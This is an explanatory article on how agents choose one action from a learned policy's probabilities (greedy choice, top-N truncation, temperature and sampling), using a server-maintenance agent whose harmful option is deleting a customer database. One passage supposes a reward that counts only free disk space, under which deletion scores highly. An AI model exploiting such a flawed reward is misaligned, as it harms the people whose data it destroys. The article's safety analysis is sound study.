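# How an agent picks one action from a learned policy's probabilities: greedy choice, top-N truncation and sampling, and what each means for safety

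## What a learned policy outputs and how one action is chosen from it

In machine learning, a policy is a function that takes what an agent currently observes and returns a probability for each action it could take. The agent can be a chess program, a robot arm or a language model that operates a computer. Engineers train a neural network to compute this function, either on records of what people did in similar situations (imitation learning) or by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes (reinforcement learning).

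A trained policy network might give 46% to one action, 30% to a second and so on down to 1% for the last, but the agent can execute only one of them. The selection rule is the procedure for choosing that action. Common rules are to execute the most probable action every time, to draw at random from the whole list, or to draw at random from the few most probable actions. The rule is often a line or two of code, and an operator can change it without retraining the network, but it has a large effect on how often the agent takes low-probability actions. Some of these are unwanted actions, meaning ones the operator would have prevented if asked.

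### From an observation to a list of probabilities

For example, a software agent might look after a server with a nearly full disk. It can choose from six fixed commands: compress the old logs (A), move them to an archive (B), ask for more storage (C), restart the service (D), do nothing (E) and delete the customer database (F), the only harmful one.

The policy's output depends only on the agent's observation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of the company's introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes an observation, which may leave things out, from a state, which is a complete description of the world. For example, the server agent's observation might contain disk usage and recent error messages but not the fact that last night's backup failed.

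The network turns the observation into one raw score per action, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little in isolation. Suppose the six logits are 3.83, 3.40, 2.71, 1.79, 0.69 and 0. A formula called the softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

Here z_a is the logit of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the agent can set. At T = 1 the six exponentials are roughly 46, 30, 15, 6, 2 and 1. They add up to 100, so the probabilities are 0.46, 0.30, 0.15, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01.

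The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all six multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out. *CoupVisor* (2026), a decision-support program, uses this in a standard precaution against numbers too large for the computer. Its code subtracts the largest score from all the others before exponentiating. An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability, however low its logit. The many actions with small probabilities make up the tail of the distribution.

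Temperature (T) changes how much the actions' probabilities differ. The ratio between two actions' probabilities is exp((z_a − z_b) / T). At T = 1, command A is 46 times as probable as F. At T = 0.5 the ratio is 46 squared, or 2,116, and at T = 2 it is the square root of 46, a little under 7. The order of the actions never changes. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top action, and as T grows without limit, all six probabilities approach one sixth. *CoupVisor*'s code keeps the temperature at or above one millionth to avoid dividing by zero.

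A robot's motor command can take any value on a continuous scale, so the policy can't list every command with its own probability. OpenAI describes the usual substitute, which is a bell curve for each dimension of the command. The network outputs the mean of each curve, and each mean is paired with a standard deviation. The agent chooses a command by adding random noise, scaled by the standard deviation, to the mean. Leaving out the noise corresponds to taking the most probable action.

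### The selection rules

Greedy selection, or argmax, executes the action with the highest probability. This is also the action with the highest logit, at any temperature, because the softmax preserves order. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a fixed tie-breaking rule in its formal definition, which is needed because several actions can share the highest probability.

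Full sampling draws one action at random, with each action having the probability the policy gives it. In practice, the computer lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. A point up to 0.46 selects A, and the ranges after that select B up to 0.76, C up to 0.91, D up to 0.97, E up to 0.99 and F up to 1. For example, a draw of 0.80 selects C, so the agent requests more storage.

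Top-N truncation discards all but the N most probable actions and samples one of the rest. It has two forms, so "top-3" alone is ambiguous. In the uniform form, each remaining action has a 1/N chance of being chosen, and the policy's probabilities only determine which actions remain. In the renormalised form, the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. With N = 3, the remaining probabilities sum to 0.91, so each is divided by 0.91 to make them sum to one. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that picks example images to show to a model and comes close to the uniform form. A similarity search returns N candidates, and in a set fraction of cases the system picks a valid one at random. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the highest estimated value.

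For the server agent the rules give these chances, in per cent:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3, uniform | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3, renormalised | 50.5 | 33.0 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full sampling (T = 1) | 46 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole distribution at T = 0.5 | 64.5 | 27.4 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
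| Whole distribution at T = 2 | 32.3 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

With the same network and the same full disk, the chance that the agent deletes the database is zero, about 0.03%, 1% or almost 5%, depending on a setting outside the network. The two top-3 rows also differ. Uniform truncation raises the chance of C from 15% to 33.3%, which is harmless here but would not be if C were the dangerous command.

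Greedy selection and full sampling behave differently only when the policy spreads its probability over several actions. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) compares the two on ordering jobs across machines, measured by the total time to finish, and reports similar results. One reason the paper gives is that after enough training, a single action can hold so much of the probability that sampling nearly always picks it. Uniform top-3 would still pick that action only a third of the time, because it gives each of the three most probable actions an equal chance.

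An agent can also switch from one rule to another. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* describes training with softmax sampling and then evaluating or deploying the greedy version as a common setting. An agent that behaved well under one rule in training may therefore behave differently under the other.

### What the probabilities mean

The meaning of the 0.46 depends on how the network was trained, and it may not be an estimate of the probability that A is right.

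Imitation learning raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. If the network fits its data well, its probabilities are close to frequencies, so 0.30 for archiving means that demonstrators archived the logs in roughly three out of ten situations like this one. The 1% on F might then reflect real mistakes by administrators. Alternatively, the data may contain no examples of F here, and the 1% may remain only because a softmax cannot produce an exact zero. A dangerous habit that most demonstrators shared would have a high probability.

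In reinforcement learning, a policy's probabilities no longer correspond to frequencies. In the basic method, the agent tries an action and receives a reward, and an update then makes that action more probable to the extent that the reward exceeded some baseline. Suppose compressing the logs earns an average reward of 10.1 and archiving them earns 10.0. With enough training, the probability of compressing can climb towards 1 even though the difference is trivial, so a probability of 0.99 does not mean that an action is far better than the alternatives. The action may simply have gained an early lead. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* warns that one action may dominate early in training, after which sampling hardly ever tries the others. The probability reflects what training reinforced, and the reward may have left out something the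 operator cares about. If the reward counted only free disk space, for example, deleting the customer database would earn a high reward.

Some systems learn a value for each action instead of action probabilities. The value estimates the total reward expected after taking that action, and a softmax turns the values into probabilities. *CoupVisor*'s code does this in one of its two modes. It divides the estimated values by the temperature T, exponentiates, normalises, and draws one action from the resulting probabilities. (In the other mode it takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a set fraction of uniformly random choices.) The softmax probabilities keep the order of the values, but how strongly they favour the better actions depends on the temperature somebody chose. If two actions have estimated values of 10 and 9, the better one gets 73% at T = 1, 99.995% at T =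 0.1, and 52.5% at T = 10. Restating the rewards in cents instead of dollars also changes the probabilities, because it multiplies every value by 100, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100.

*Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) studies a network that learns to copy a softmax over a teacher's estimated costs. By those estimates, an action drawn from the teacher's softmax costs on average at most T × ln(number of actions) more than the lowest-cost action, or the largest possible cost gap if that is smaller. For six actions at T = 1, the first limit is about 1.8 units of cost. The sampling term stays in the guarantee even when the copy is perfect, so the paper gives separate guarantees for greedy selection and sampling from the same learned distribution. The bound applies only to the average, and it inherits any error in the cost estimates.

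The softmax makes the six probabilities sum to one whatever the actions are, so none of them can be read as the probability that an action is safe. They would still sum to one if every command on the menu destroyed data, and lowering all six logits by the same amount would not change them. Expressing how safe each action is would take six separate numbers, each free to be near 0 or near 1 regardless of the others. The zeros in the last column of the table are due only to F's rank. If F had the 0.46 probability, greedy selection would delete the database every time, and full sampling would delete it in 46% of cases.

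### When an action consists of many tokens

A language-model agent normally builds an action one token at a time instead of scoring whole actions. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token's probability depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) gives the probability of a token sequence as the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. A command of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.99, therefore has a probability of about 0.82.

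Several token sequences can decode to the same action, for instance when they differ only by a stray space. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) therefore defines an action's probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that decode to it. The definition includes a restriction that the paper regards as typical of deployed agents: at each position, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero and renormalises the rest. Each action then has one probability, and these sum to one, as they do for the server agent. The probabilities depend on both the model and its harness, the surrounding software that decides which parts of the history the model reads, so the same model can have different probabilities in another harness.

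Getting from an observation to an action therefore takes more than a single softmax. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) describes three steps. First, a template wraps the observation in a prompt. The model then generates text under sampling settings such as temperature and top-k, which is top-N truncation applied to tokens. Finally, a parser extracts an action from the text, with a fallback if it finds no valid one. In the paper's two grid games, Snake and Frozen Lake, the fallback is to do nothing that turn. The paper treats the sampling settings as part of the policy. For safety, it is more useful to consider the settings and the network separately, because an operator can change the settings in a second but can change the network only by training it.

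Those settings act on tokens, so the percentages in the table do not apply to whole commands. A top-3 limit on tokens allows up to 3⁵ = 243 five-token sequences. A harmful command remains possible whenever each of its tokens ranks in the top three at its position, even if the whole command ranks far lower among commands. Greedy choice of tokens can also miss the most probable action.

Temperature also has a different effect when it is applied to each token instead of to whole actions. Suppose the first token is equally likely to be either of two commands. The first command needs nothing more, and the second takes one of two file names, also equally likely. The three possible actions then have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A temperature of 0.5 applied to whole actions would raise the first to 67%. The same temperature applied to each token leaves it at 50%, because the options at each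 step are equally likely.

Researchers training a policy have to decide which unit to treat as the action. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes a token-level view, in which each next token is an action, from a sequence-level view, in which the complete response is the action. The complete response is the natural unit for anything that happens outside the model, since a half-written delete command has no effect. Some robot policies now raise the same question. In *OAT* (2026), the policy samples tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into a chunk of continuous motor commands. The early tokens set the coarse shape of the movement and the later ones refine it, so a bad sample should matter more early in the sequence.

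A language model's probabilities usually mix two of the origins described above. Training on human text makes them something like frequencies of what people write next, and reinforcement learning then shifts them towards what earned reward. Dilkes and colleagues use a training objective that combines both influences, with a reward that shifts the token probabilities and a penalty that keeps them near those of the original model. The probability of a whole action is even harder to calculate when the model writes out its reasoning first, because it is a sum over every text that could end in that action. There are far too many such texts to list, so the practical way to estimate the probability is to run the agent many times on the same observation and count how often it chooses the action.

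## Always taking the most probable action

Engineers often train a policy with randomly drawn actions, then switch to greedy selection when they deploy it. A well-known mathematical result supports this practice only under certain conditions, and greedy selection can fail completely when those conditions do not hold.

### Why engineers switch off the randomness

An agent needs some exploration during training, because if it always repeats the action that currently looks best, it never learns what the others lead to. Once training ends, the agent no longer learns, so randomly departing from the best action only reduces its reward.

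The mathematical argument concerns the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier steps. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) cites the standard result that every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state.

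To see why, let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that draws its action from the probabilities π(a|s) gets, on average,

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) ≤ max_a Q(s, a)

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Suppose that for the server agent with the full disk, the six commands A to F are worth 10, 9, 8, 5, 0 and −500. Full sampling then earns 3.8 on average and greedy selection earns 10. Of the 6.2 points lost, about 5 come from the 1% chance of deleting the database.

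This argument shows only that some deterministic policy is optimal. Greedy selection picks the most probable action, which may not have the highest value. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, point out that a common training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), maximises the reward of the policy that samples its actions. That objective does not directly reward the policy for performing well when it acts greedily.

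A robot with continuous commands can switch off the randomness by sending the mean command without the added noise. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe this as common practice and give reasons for it besides reward. They write that random controllers lack robustness, safety and traceability, and typically fall short of the standards for autonomous driving, industrial plants and robots. Traceability helps after an accident, for example, because investigators can reproduce a noiseless policy's command from the recorded observation, whereas with a noisy policy they would also need a record of the noise. These reasons motivate the paper, but its theoretical results concern how well and how quickly training finds the best deterministic policy.

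The amount of noise during training affects how well the policy performs once the noise is removed. With little noise, the policy being trained is close to the one that will eventually run, but learning can become very slow or get stuck on a poor solution. More noise makes the agent explore more, but it learns behaviour suited to noisy actions. For example, a robot that learned to walk near a ledge while its steps varied by half a metre might keep a wide margin that it no longer needs once its steps are exact. Montenegro and colleagues analyse how to set the noise to balance these two effects.

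The analysis assumes that rewards and the chances of each next state change gradually with the command, as when moving an arm one millimetre further barely changes the outcome. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of command, noise with standard deviation σ in a single dimension changes the average reward of that step by at most L × σ. Switching off small noise therefore has a small effect on that step. This limit does not apply when the agent chooses from a list of separate commands, such as archiving logs or deleting a database, because there are no small steps between them.

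Jang and colleagues tested greedy selection directly on menus of separate actions. They trained 40 PPO agents, five for each of eight Atari video games, and then ran every agent under eleven selection rules for 100 games per rule. The networks stayed the same throughout. The mean scores were:

| Game | Greedy | Full sampling (T = 1) | Best of the eleven rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 (T = 0.5) |
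| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | Greedy |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 242 (T = 0.5) |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 (T = 0.1) |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 (T = 1, least probable action removed) |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 (T = 0.1) |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | Greedy |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | Greedy |

The paper's main result is that greedy selection scored highest in only three of eight games. This comparison puts greedy selection at a disadvantage because its rival in each game is whichever of ten other rules scored best. Some of the margins are also tiny. In Enduro, the gap is under 2%, while scores varied by about a quarter of the mean from one play to the next. Compared with full sampling alone, greedy selection scored higher in five of the eight games, with large margins in Qbert and KungFuMaster.

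The gains from sampling over greedy selection are harder to dismiss in Breakout and KungFuMaster. A temperature of 0.5 raised the Breakout score by 57%, and a temperature of 0.1 raised the KungFuMaster score by 37%. At T = 0.1 the agent is almost greedy. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 46% and 30%, the second drops to about 1.4%. The remaining randomness matters mainly when two actions are nearly tied, so some variation in those cases seems to have helped a great deal in KungFuMaster. Greedy selection was also less consistent than mild sampling in both games. In KungFuMaster the standard deviation of the scores was 54% of the mean under greedy selection and 23% at T = 0.5, although the mean was also lower at T = 0.5. In Pong, by contrast, every greedy game ended with the maximum score of 21.

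Jang and colleagues also suggest why randomness hurts in some games. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward still to come, and after improbable actions the outcome was usually worse than predicted. They conclude that this network predicts too much reward in situations that were rare in training, and that greedy selection works by keeping the agent out of them. The evidence for this is weak. The prediction is an average over everything the policy might do, so even a perfect prediction would be too high after an action the agent had learned to avoid. PPO also does not use the prediction network to choose actions, so the network's errors cannot directly lower the score. The simpler explanation is that improbable actions are often bad.

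Choosing between greedy selection and sampling sometimes hardly matters because the actions are interchangeable. The job-shop study, *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems*, gives this as a second reason why the two methods led to similar finishing times. Its agent picks a scheduling rule, such as "first in, first out", which then determines the job. Two scheduling rules with similar probabilities may lead to the same job, in which case sampling one instead of the other changes nothing. The study's benchmark figures fit this explanation, since three of its seven scheduling rules produce identical finishing times on all eight problems listed.

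### Loops when different situations look the same

The argument for greedy selection depends on the agent observing the full state. In a partially observable problem, two situations that call for different actions can look identical. A deterministic policy without memory must then take the same action in both.

A standard textbook example is a corridor of three squares with a goal beyond the right-hand end. The agent starts in the leftmost square, loses one point per step, and can choose "left" or "right". In the first and third squares the actions work as expected, except that choosing "left" in the first square has no effect. In the middle square, "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. The agent cannot tell the squares apart, so its whole policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing "right".

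An agent that always chooses "right" moves from the first square to the second, back to the first, and so on for ever. An agent that always chooses "left" never leaves the first square. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the expected total rewards v₁, v₂ and v₃ from the three squares satisfy

v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

and solving them for the starting square gives

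v₁ = 2(p − 2) / (p(1 − p))

This is highest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, where the agent needs 11.66 steps on average. Choosing each action with equal probability takes 12 steps. At p = 0.95 the average rises to 44, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Training might therefore find the best policy, which picks "right" 59% of the time and "left" 41%, but under greedy selection the agent would always pick "right" and never reach the goal.

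Singh and colleagues prove that restricting an agent to a deterministic policy can reduce its reward by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, two states look identical to the agent. In one state, action A earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while B loses R and keeps the agent in place. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing A or B with equal probability earns zero on average. If R = 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the best deterministic policy earns a total of −8, while the random policy's expected total is 0. This gap grows in proportion to R.

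The agent in this example could do better without randomness by remembering its last action and alternating between A and B. It would lose at most once and then win at every step, for a total of at least 8. In the corridor, an agent that could count its steps would choose "right", "left", "right" and arrive in three. So when a greedy agent gets stuck in a loop, better sensors or a memory are usually a better fix than random actions, if the engineers can provide them.

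An agent can face the same difficulty even when its sensors show everything around it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) show that an agent trained in a limited number of environments in effect faces a partially observable problem when placed in a new one, because its training does not settle how the new environment works. For example, a delivery robot may have trained in buildings where 55% of the doors opened with a push and 45% with a pull. In a new building, a greedy robot without memory keeps pushing a door that needs pulling and never opens it. A robot that samples opens it after a little over two attempts on average, and a robot with a memory would push once and then pull. Ghosh and colleagues propose a method that uses several models together (an ensemble), rather than simply recommending sampling. They report significant gains over existing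 methods on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically.

Loops also appear in learned planners. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) trained neural networks to estimate how far a puzzle is from its solution, then tested them on larger puzzles. The puzzles included stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck and plane. At each step the planner moved to the next state with the lowest estimate, which is greedy selection applied to values instead of probabilities. It solved 209 of 269 problems. When the researchers had it choose the best state it had not already visited, it solved 243 with the same networks. In the package-delivery puzzles, the number solved rose from 0 to 17 out of 28.

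Plain greedy selection solved every puzzle in four of the eight kinds, so loops are not inevitable. They were common where the network could not represent something it needed, such as which city a package is in while it is inside a vehicle. When Ståhlberg and colleagues supplied that information, the planner solved all 28 delivery problems if it kept a list of visited states, but only 4 if it didn't. In the original delivery puzzles, the plans that avoided loops were still almost ten times as long as the shortest ones, where the researchers could compute those. The method also requires predicting exactly which state each move leads to, which a robot in a crowded building or an agent on the web often can't do.

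Jang and colleagues recount that early evaluations of one well-known family of Atari-playing agents used a cruder guard against loops, making the agent act at random about 5% of the time. Later work dropped this in favour of fully greedy play. They suggest that loops and look-alike screens may explain why mild randomness helped in games such as Breakout, but their experiment did not test this.

Language models can also get stuck when they always pick the most probable token, and may repeat a sentence or a command until they reach the length limit. Once a text has repeated a phrase twice, a third repetition becomes more likely. With sampling, a less probable token will sometimes break the pattern. An agent can also get stuck if its software shows the model only the current screen and a failed command leaves that screen unchanged. The model then receives the same prompt and, apart from small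 numerical differences between runs, issues the same command. Including the earlier failures in the prompt may lead the model to try something else.

### When the safe actions split the probability

Greedy selection compares the probabilities of single actions, without combining those of actions that amount to the same thing. Suppose the server agent has a different set of actions, and its policy gives 40% to deleting the old backups, which is harmful, and 20% each to the safe actions of compressing the logs, archiving them and asking for more storage. Greedy selection would delete the backups every time, whereas full sampling would choose a safe action 60% of the time.

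If the policy learned from administrators' records, these numbers would mean that 60% of the administrators kept the backups but disagreed about what to do instead. The same thing happens in an election when three similar candidates divide a majority between them and a fourth wins. If the harmful action has probability h and k safe actions share the rest equally, greedy selection is harmful whenever

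h > (1 − h) / k, or equivalently h > 1 / (k + 1)

With three safe actions the threshold is 25%, and with nine it is 10%. Adding safe actions can therefore make a greedy agent more dangerous, if they take probability from the other safe actions and not from the harmful one.

The outcome also depends on how the designer divides the menu into commands. If the designer had listed the three safe commands as one, "free up space without deleting backups", that command would have a probability of 60% and greedy selection would pick it every time, even though the records and the disk would be the same. One possible fix is to add up the probabilities of actions with similar effects, choose the most probable group, and then choose the most probable action within it. Somebody has to define the groups, which is manageable for a menu of six commands but much harder for an agent that can type anything into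 a terminal.

Greedy selection avoids a harmful action whenever a single safe action is more probable, even if the harmful one has a probability of 40% and the safe one 60%. Near a tie, however, a small change in the probabilities can take the agent from never doing harm to always doing it. If one safe action has 51% and the harmful one 49%, retraining that shifts two percentage points from the safe action to the harmful one makes every copy of the agent choose the harmful action in that situation. Under full sampling, the same shift would raise the chance of harm only from 49% to 51%.

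### Limits on average cost

Operators sometimes want an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of something else, such as energy use, complaints or near misses, below a limit. A constrained Markov decision process models this problem by adding one or more such limits to an ordinary Markov decision process. With a limit, the best policy may have to be random even if the agent observes everything.

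For example, a delivery robot chooses between a fast route through a crowded hall and a slow route around it. The fast route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the slow route has a reward and a cost of 0. The operator allows an average cost of at most 0.6 per trip. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best policy within the limit has p = 0.6. Under greedy selection, the robot takes the fast route on every trip, because that route's probability of 0.6 is higher than the slow route's 0.4. The average cost rises to 1, which is two thirds over the limit.

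With a limit of 0.4, the best policy takes the fast route 40% of the time, but its greedy version never does. The robot stays within the limit but earns nothing. In both cases, the average cost measured in training does not apply to the greedy robot, so the operator has to measure it again after changing the rule for choosing actions.

Here, too, a robot can use memory instead of randomness. If it follows a fixed schedule and takes the fast route on three of every five trips, its average cost is exactly 0.6. A robot that works in many buildings could also take the fast route in some and the slow route in the others. Greedy selection will not produce such an arrangement by itself. If the policy gives the fast route a probability of 60% in every building, the greedy robot takes it in all of them.

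An average may also be the wrong kind of limit. If the cost stands for hitting somebody, few operators would accept a policy that meets the average limit but still hits people on some trips. They would want the limit to hold on every trip. The robot in this example would then always take the slow route, and greedy selection would not change that.

### Most probable tokens and most probable actions

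For a language-model agent, "greedy" normally means picking the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable command. Suppose the first token is "delete" with probability 0.6 or "archive" with probability 0.4. "Archive" is a complete command, but "delete" needs a target, and the model gives two targets equal probability. Each delete command then has probability 0.3, so archiving is the most probable command at 0.4. Greedy token choice still starts with "delete", and the agent can then only delete something.

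A command built by taking the most probable token at each step can be improbable as a whole. If the top token has a probability of 0.8 at each of ten positions, the full command has a probability of about 11%, yet the agent issues it every time. When the agent has a short list of permitted commands, the software can find the most probable one by multiplying the token probabilities for each command and comparing the results. Free text has too many possibilities to check this way. Beam search, a common compromise, keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of only one, but it can still miss the most probable complete text.

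When an agent greedily chooses one token at a time, its action can depend on how the commands are spelled, even if the probability of each whole command stays the same. Suppose deleting the backups has a probability of 40% and three safe commands have 20% each. An agent that chooses the most probable whole command deletes the backups. If all three safe commands begin with the token "keep", an agent that chooses token by token picks "keep", which has 60%, and ends up with a safe command. If they begin with three different tokens, it picks "delete" and deletes the backups.

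The greedy action is even harder to predict when the model writes out its reasoning before acting. A greedy model writes one chain of reasoning and takes the action at the end of it. If 70% of sampled chains end with a request for help and 30% with a deletion, the greedy chain could still end with a deletion. An operator who has estimated these probabilities from sampled runs would therefore also have to run the agent greedily to find out which action it takes.

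## Drawing the action from the whole distribution

Full sampling lets an agent explore, which reinforcement learning depends on, but the agent also regularly executes actions that are second, third or last in its policy's ranking.

### How the draw works

The software draws an action by comparing one random number with a running total of the probabilities. Successive draws are independent, so an agent that has chosen A ten times in a row is no more likely to choose something else next time.

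A second method selects each action with the same probability as the first. The software draws a separate random number u for each action, adds −ln(−ln u) to that action's logit, and executes the action with the highest result. Full sampling is equivalent to greedy selection on noisy logits, much as a robot adds noise to its mean command. At a temperature T, the software multiplies the noise by T. Command F's logit is 3.83 below A's, so the software executes F only when F's noise exceeds A's by more than 3.83 and F's total is also higher than those of the other four commands.

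### Why training needs sampled actions

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, adjust the network in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a single decision, that direction is

Σ_a π(a) (R(a) − b) ∇ ln π(a)

where R(a) is the reward for action a, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and ∇ ln π(a) is the direction of change in the network that makes a more probable. To compute the whole sum, the agent would have to try every action in the same situation. But each term has the weight π(a), so the agent can draw actions from π and average (R − b) ∇ ln π over the draws. With enough draws, this average approaches the full sum. An agent that always took the most probable action would only ever see one term.

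*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula for training language models on human preferences. Here the action is a whole response, and the formula averages over responses sampled from the model being trained.

The study notes *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction* describe a simple version that updates the logits directly. If the reward R is above the baseline b, the chosen action's logit rises by α(R − b)(1 − π), where α is a step size and π is that action's probability. Every other logit falls by α(R − b) times its own action's probability. If the reward is below the baseline, the chosen action's logit falls and the others rise.

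Suppose the server agent's baseline is 10, and it draws C, asking for more storage, which earns 14. With α = 0.1, the logit of C rises by 0.34 and that of A falls by 0.18. The probability of C rises from 15% to 22%, and that of A falls from 46% to 40%. An agent that acted greedily during training would have chosen A. If A earns 10 every time, the reward always equals the baseline, so every update is zero and the agent never learns that C is better.

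An agent that samples from the whole distribution is slow to try unlikely actions. If an action has a probability of 1% when the disk is full, the agent has to encounter a full disk 100 times on average to try it for the first time, and there is a 37% chance that it still hasn't tried it after 100.

An engineer can also use records of sampled actions to estimate how well another selection rule would do. If the agent handled 1,000 full disks under full sampling, it chose A in about 460 cases, and the average reward in those cases estimates what greedy selection would earn. A greedy agent's records can't be used to estimate how well full sampling would do, because they contain only A. The estimate becomes unreliable for long tasks. If the top action has a probability of 46% at each of ten steps, only about one sampled run in 2,400 follows the greedy choice at every step.

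### Softmax sampling and epsilon-greedy

Agents that learn a value for each action often explore with the epsilon-greedy rule. With a small probability ε, the agent picks uniformly at random from all the actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's online textbook on artificial intelligence, points out that this rule treats every action except the best one alike. Sampling from a softmax over the values makes the agent try actions with higher estimated values more often.

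With ε = 0.1, the server agent using epsilon-greedy executes A about 91.7% of the time and each of the other five commands about 1.7% of the time. It therefore deletes the database as often as it archives the logs. Full sampling deletes the database less often (1%), even though it picks the best action only half as often. With the values used earlier, from 10 for A down to −500 for F, epsilon-greedy averages 1.2, compared with 3.8 for full sampling and 10 for greedy selection.

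Ignoring the estimates helps when they are wrong. Suppose the agent's first request for storage coincided with an outage at the supplier, leaving C with an estimated value of −10 against 10 for A. A softmax at T = 1 would make C about two billionths as probable as A, so the agent would practically never try C again. Epsilon-greedy would retry it about once in 60 decisions, often enough to correct the estimate eventually.

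Poole and Mackworth describe two rules that, unlike the previous two, consider how often the agent has already tried each action. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, typically c√(ln t / n), where t is the number of decisions so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried that action, and c sets the size of the bonus. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. An action's bonus grows until the agent tries it again, so UCB explores without any random draw. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible value for each action from a distribution that is wide for little-tried actions and narrow for familiar ones, and the agent takes the action with the highest drawn value.

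### Sampled openings in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, changed its selection rule partway through each training game. Before every move, it searched possible continuations and counted its visits N to each candidate move. It then chose a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), which is a softmax with logits ln N and temperature τ.

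For the first 30 moves, τ was 1. If the search had visited three moves 800, 600 and 200 times, the program played them with probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. After that, τ was close to zero, so the program played the most-visited move almost every time. Sampling in the opening gave it widely varied positions to learn from. Near-greedy play afterwards probably made the results more informative, since a random blunder late in a game can give the win to the side that had played worse. When DeepMind compared versions of the network, it set τ close to zero from the first move to get the strongest play.

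*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a more recent Go program that trains without search. QZero uses entropy-regularised Q-learning, in which the agent earns extra reward for keeping its probabilities spread out. The best policy under this objective is a softmax over the action values, so training aims for a policy with some randomness. That randomness can also make the program harder for an opponent to exploit.

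### What sampling costs in accuracy

Suppose that exactly one of the server agent's six commands is right and that the policy's probabilities are the true chances of each being the right one. Greedy selection is right 46% of the time. A sampling agent chooses A 46% of the time and is right in 46% of those cases, chooses B 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those, and so on. Its overall chance of being right is the sum of the squares:

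0.46² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.06² + 0.02² + 0.01² ≈ 0.33

The agent is right 39% of the time at T = 0.5 and 26% of the time at T = 2. Under these assumptions, no temperature beats greedy selection, because the agent's accuracy is an average of the six probabilities and can't exceed the largest one.

The loss is small when the policy is confident. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, where p is at least one half, sampling instead of choosing greedily lowers the chance of being right by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The loss is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points. At p = 0.99 it is about one point, and at p = 0.5 it is zero because the agent is guessing either way. These figures count every mistake equally, even though archiving logs that should have been compressed does little harm and deleting the database even once is a disaster.

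*Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* extends its limit on the cost of sampling from a single decision to a whole task. Its agent, trained to copy a teacher's softmax, decides which pieces of evidence to buy before making a prediction. If the task allows at most h decisions, a sampling agent's average cost exceeds that of the best policy by at most

h × min(B, T ln h) + B√(hE / 2w) + 2δ

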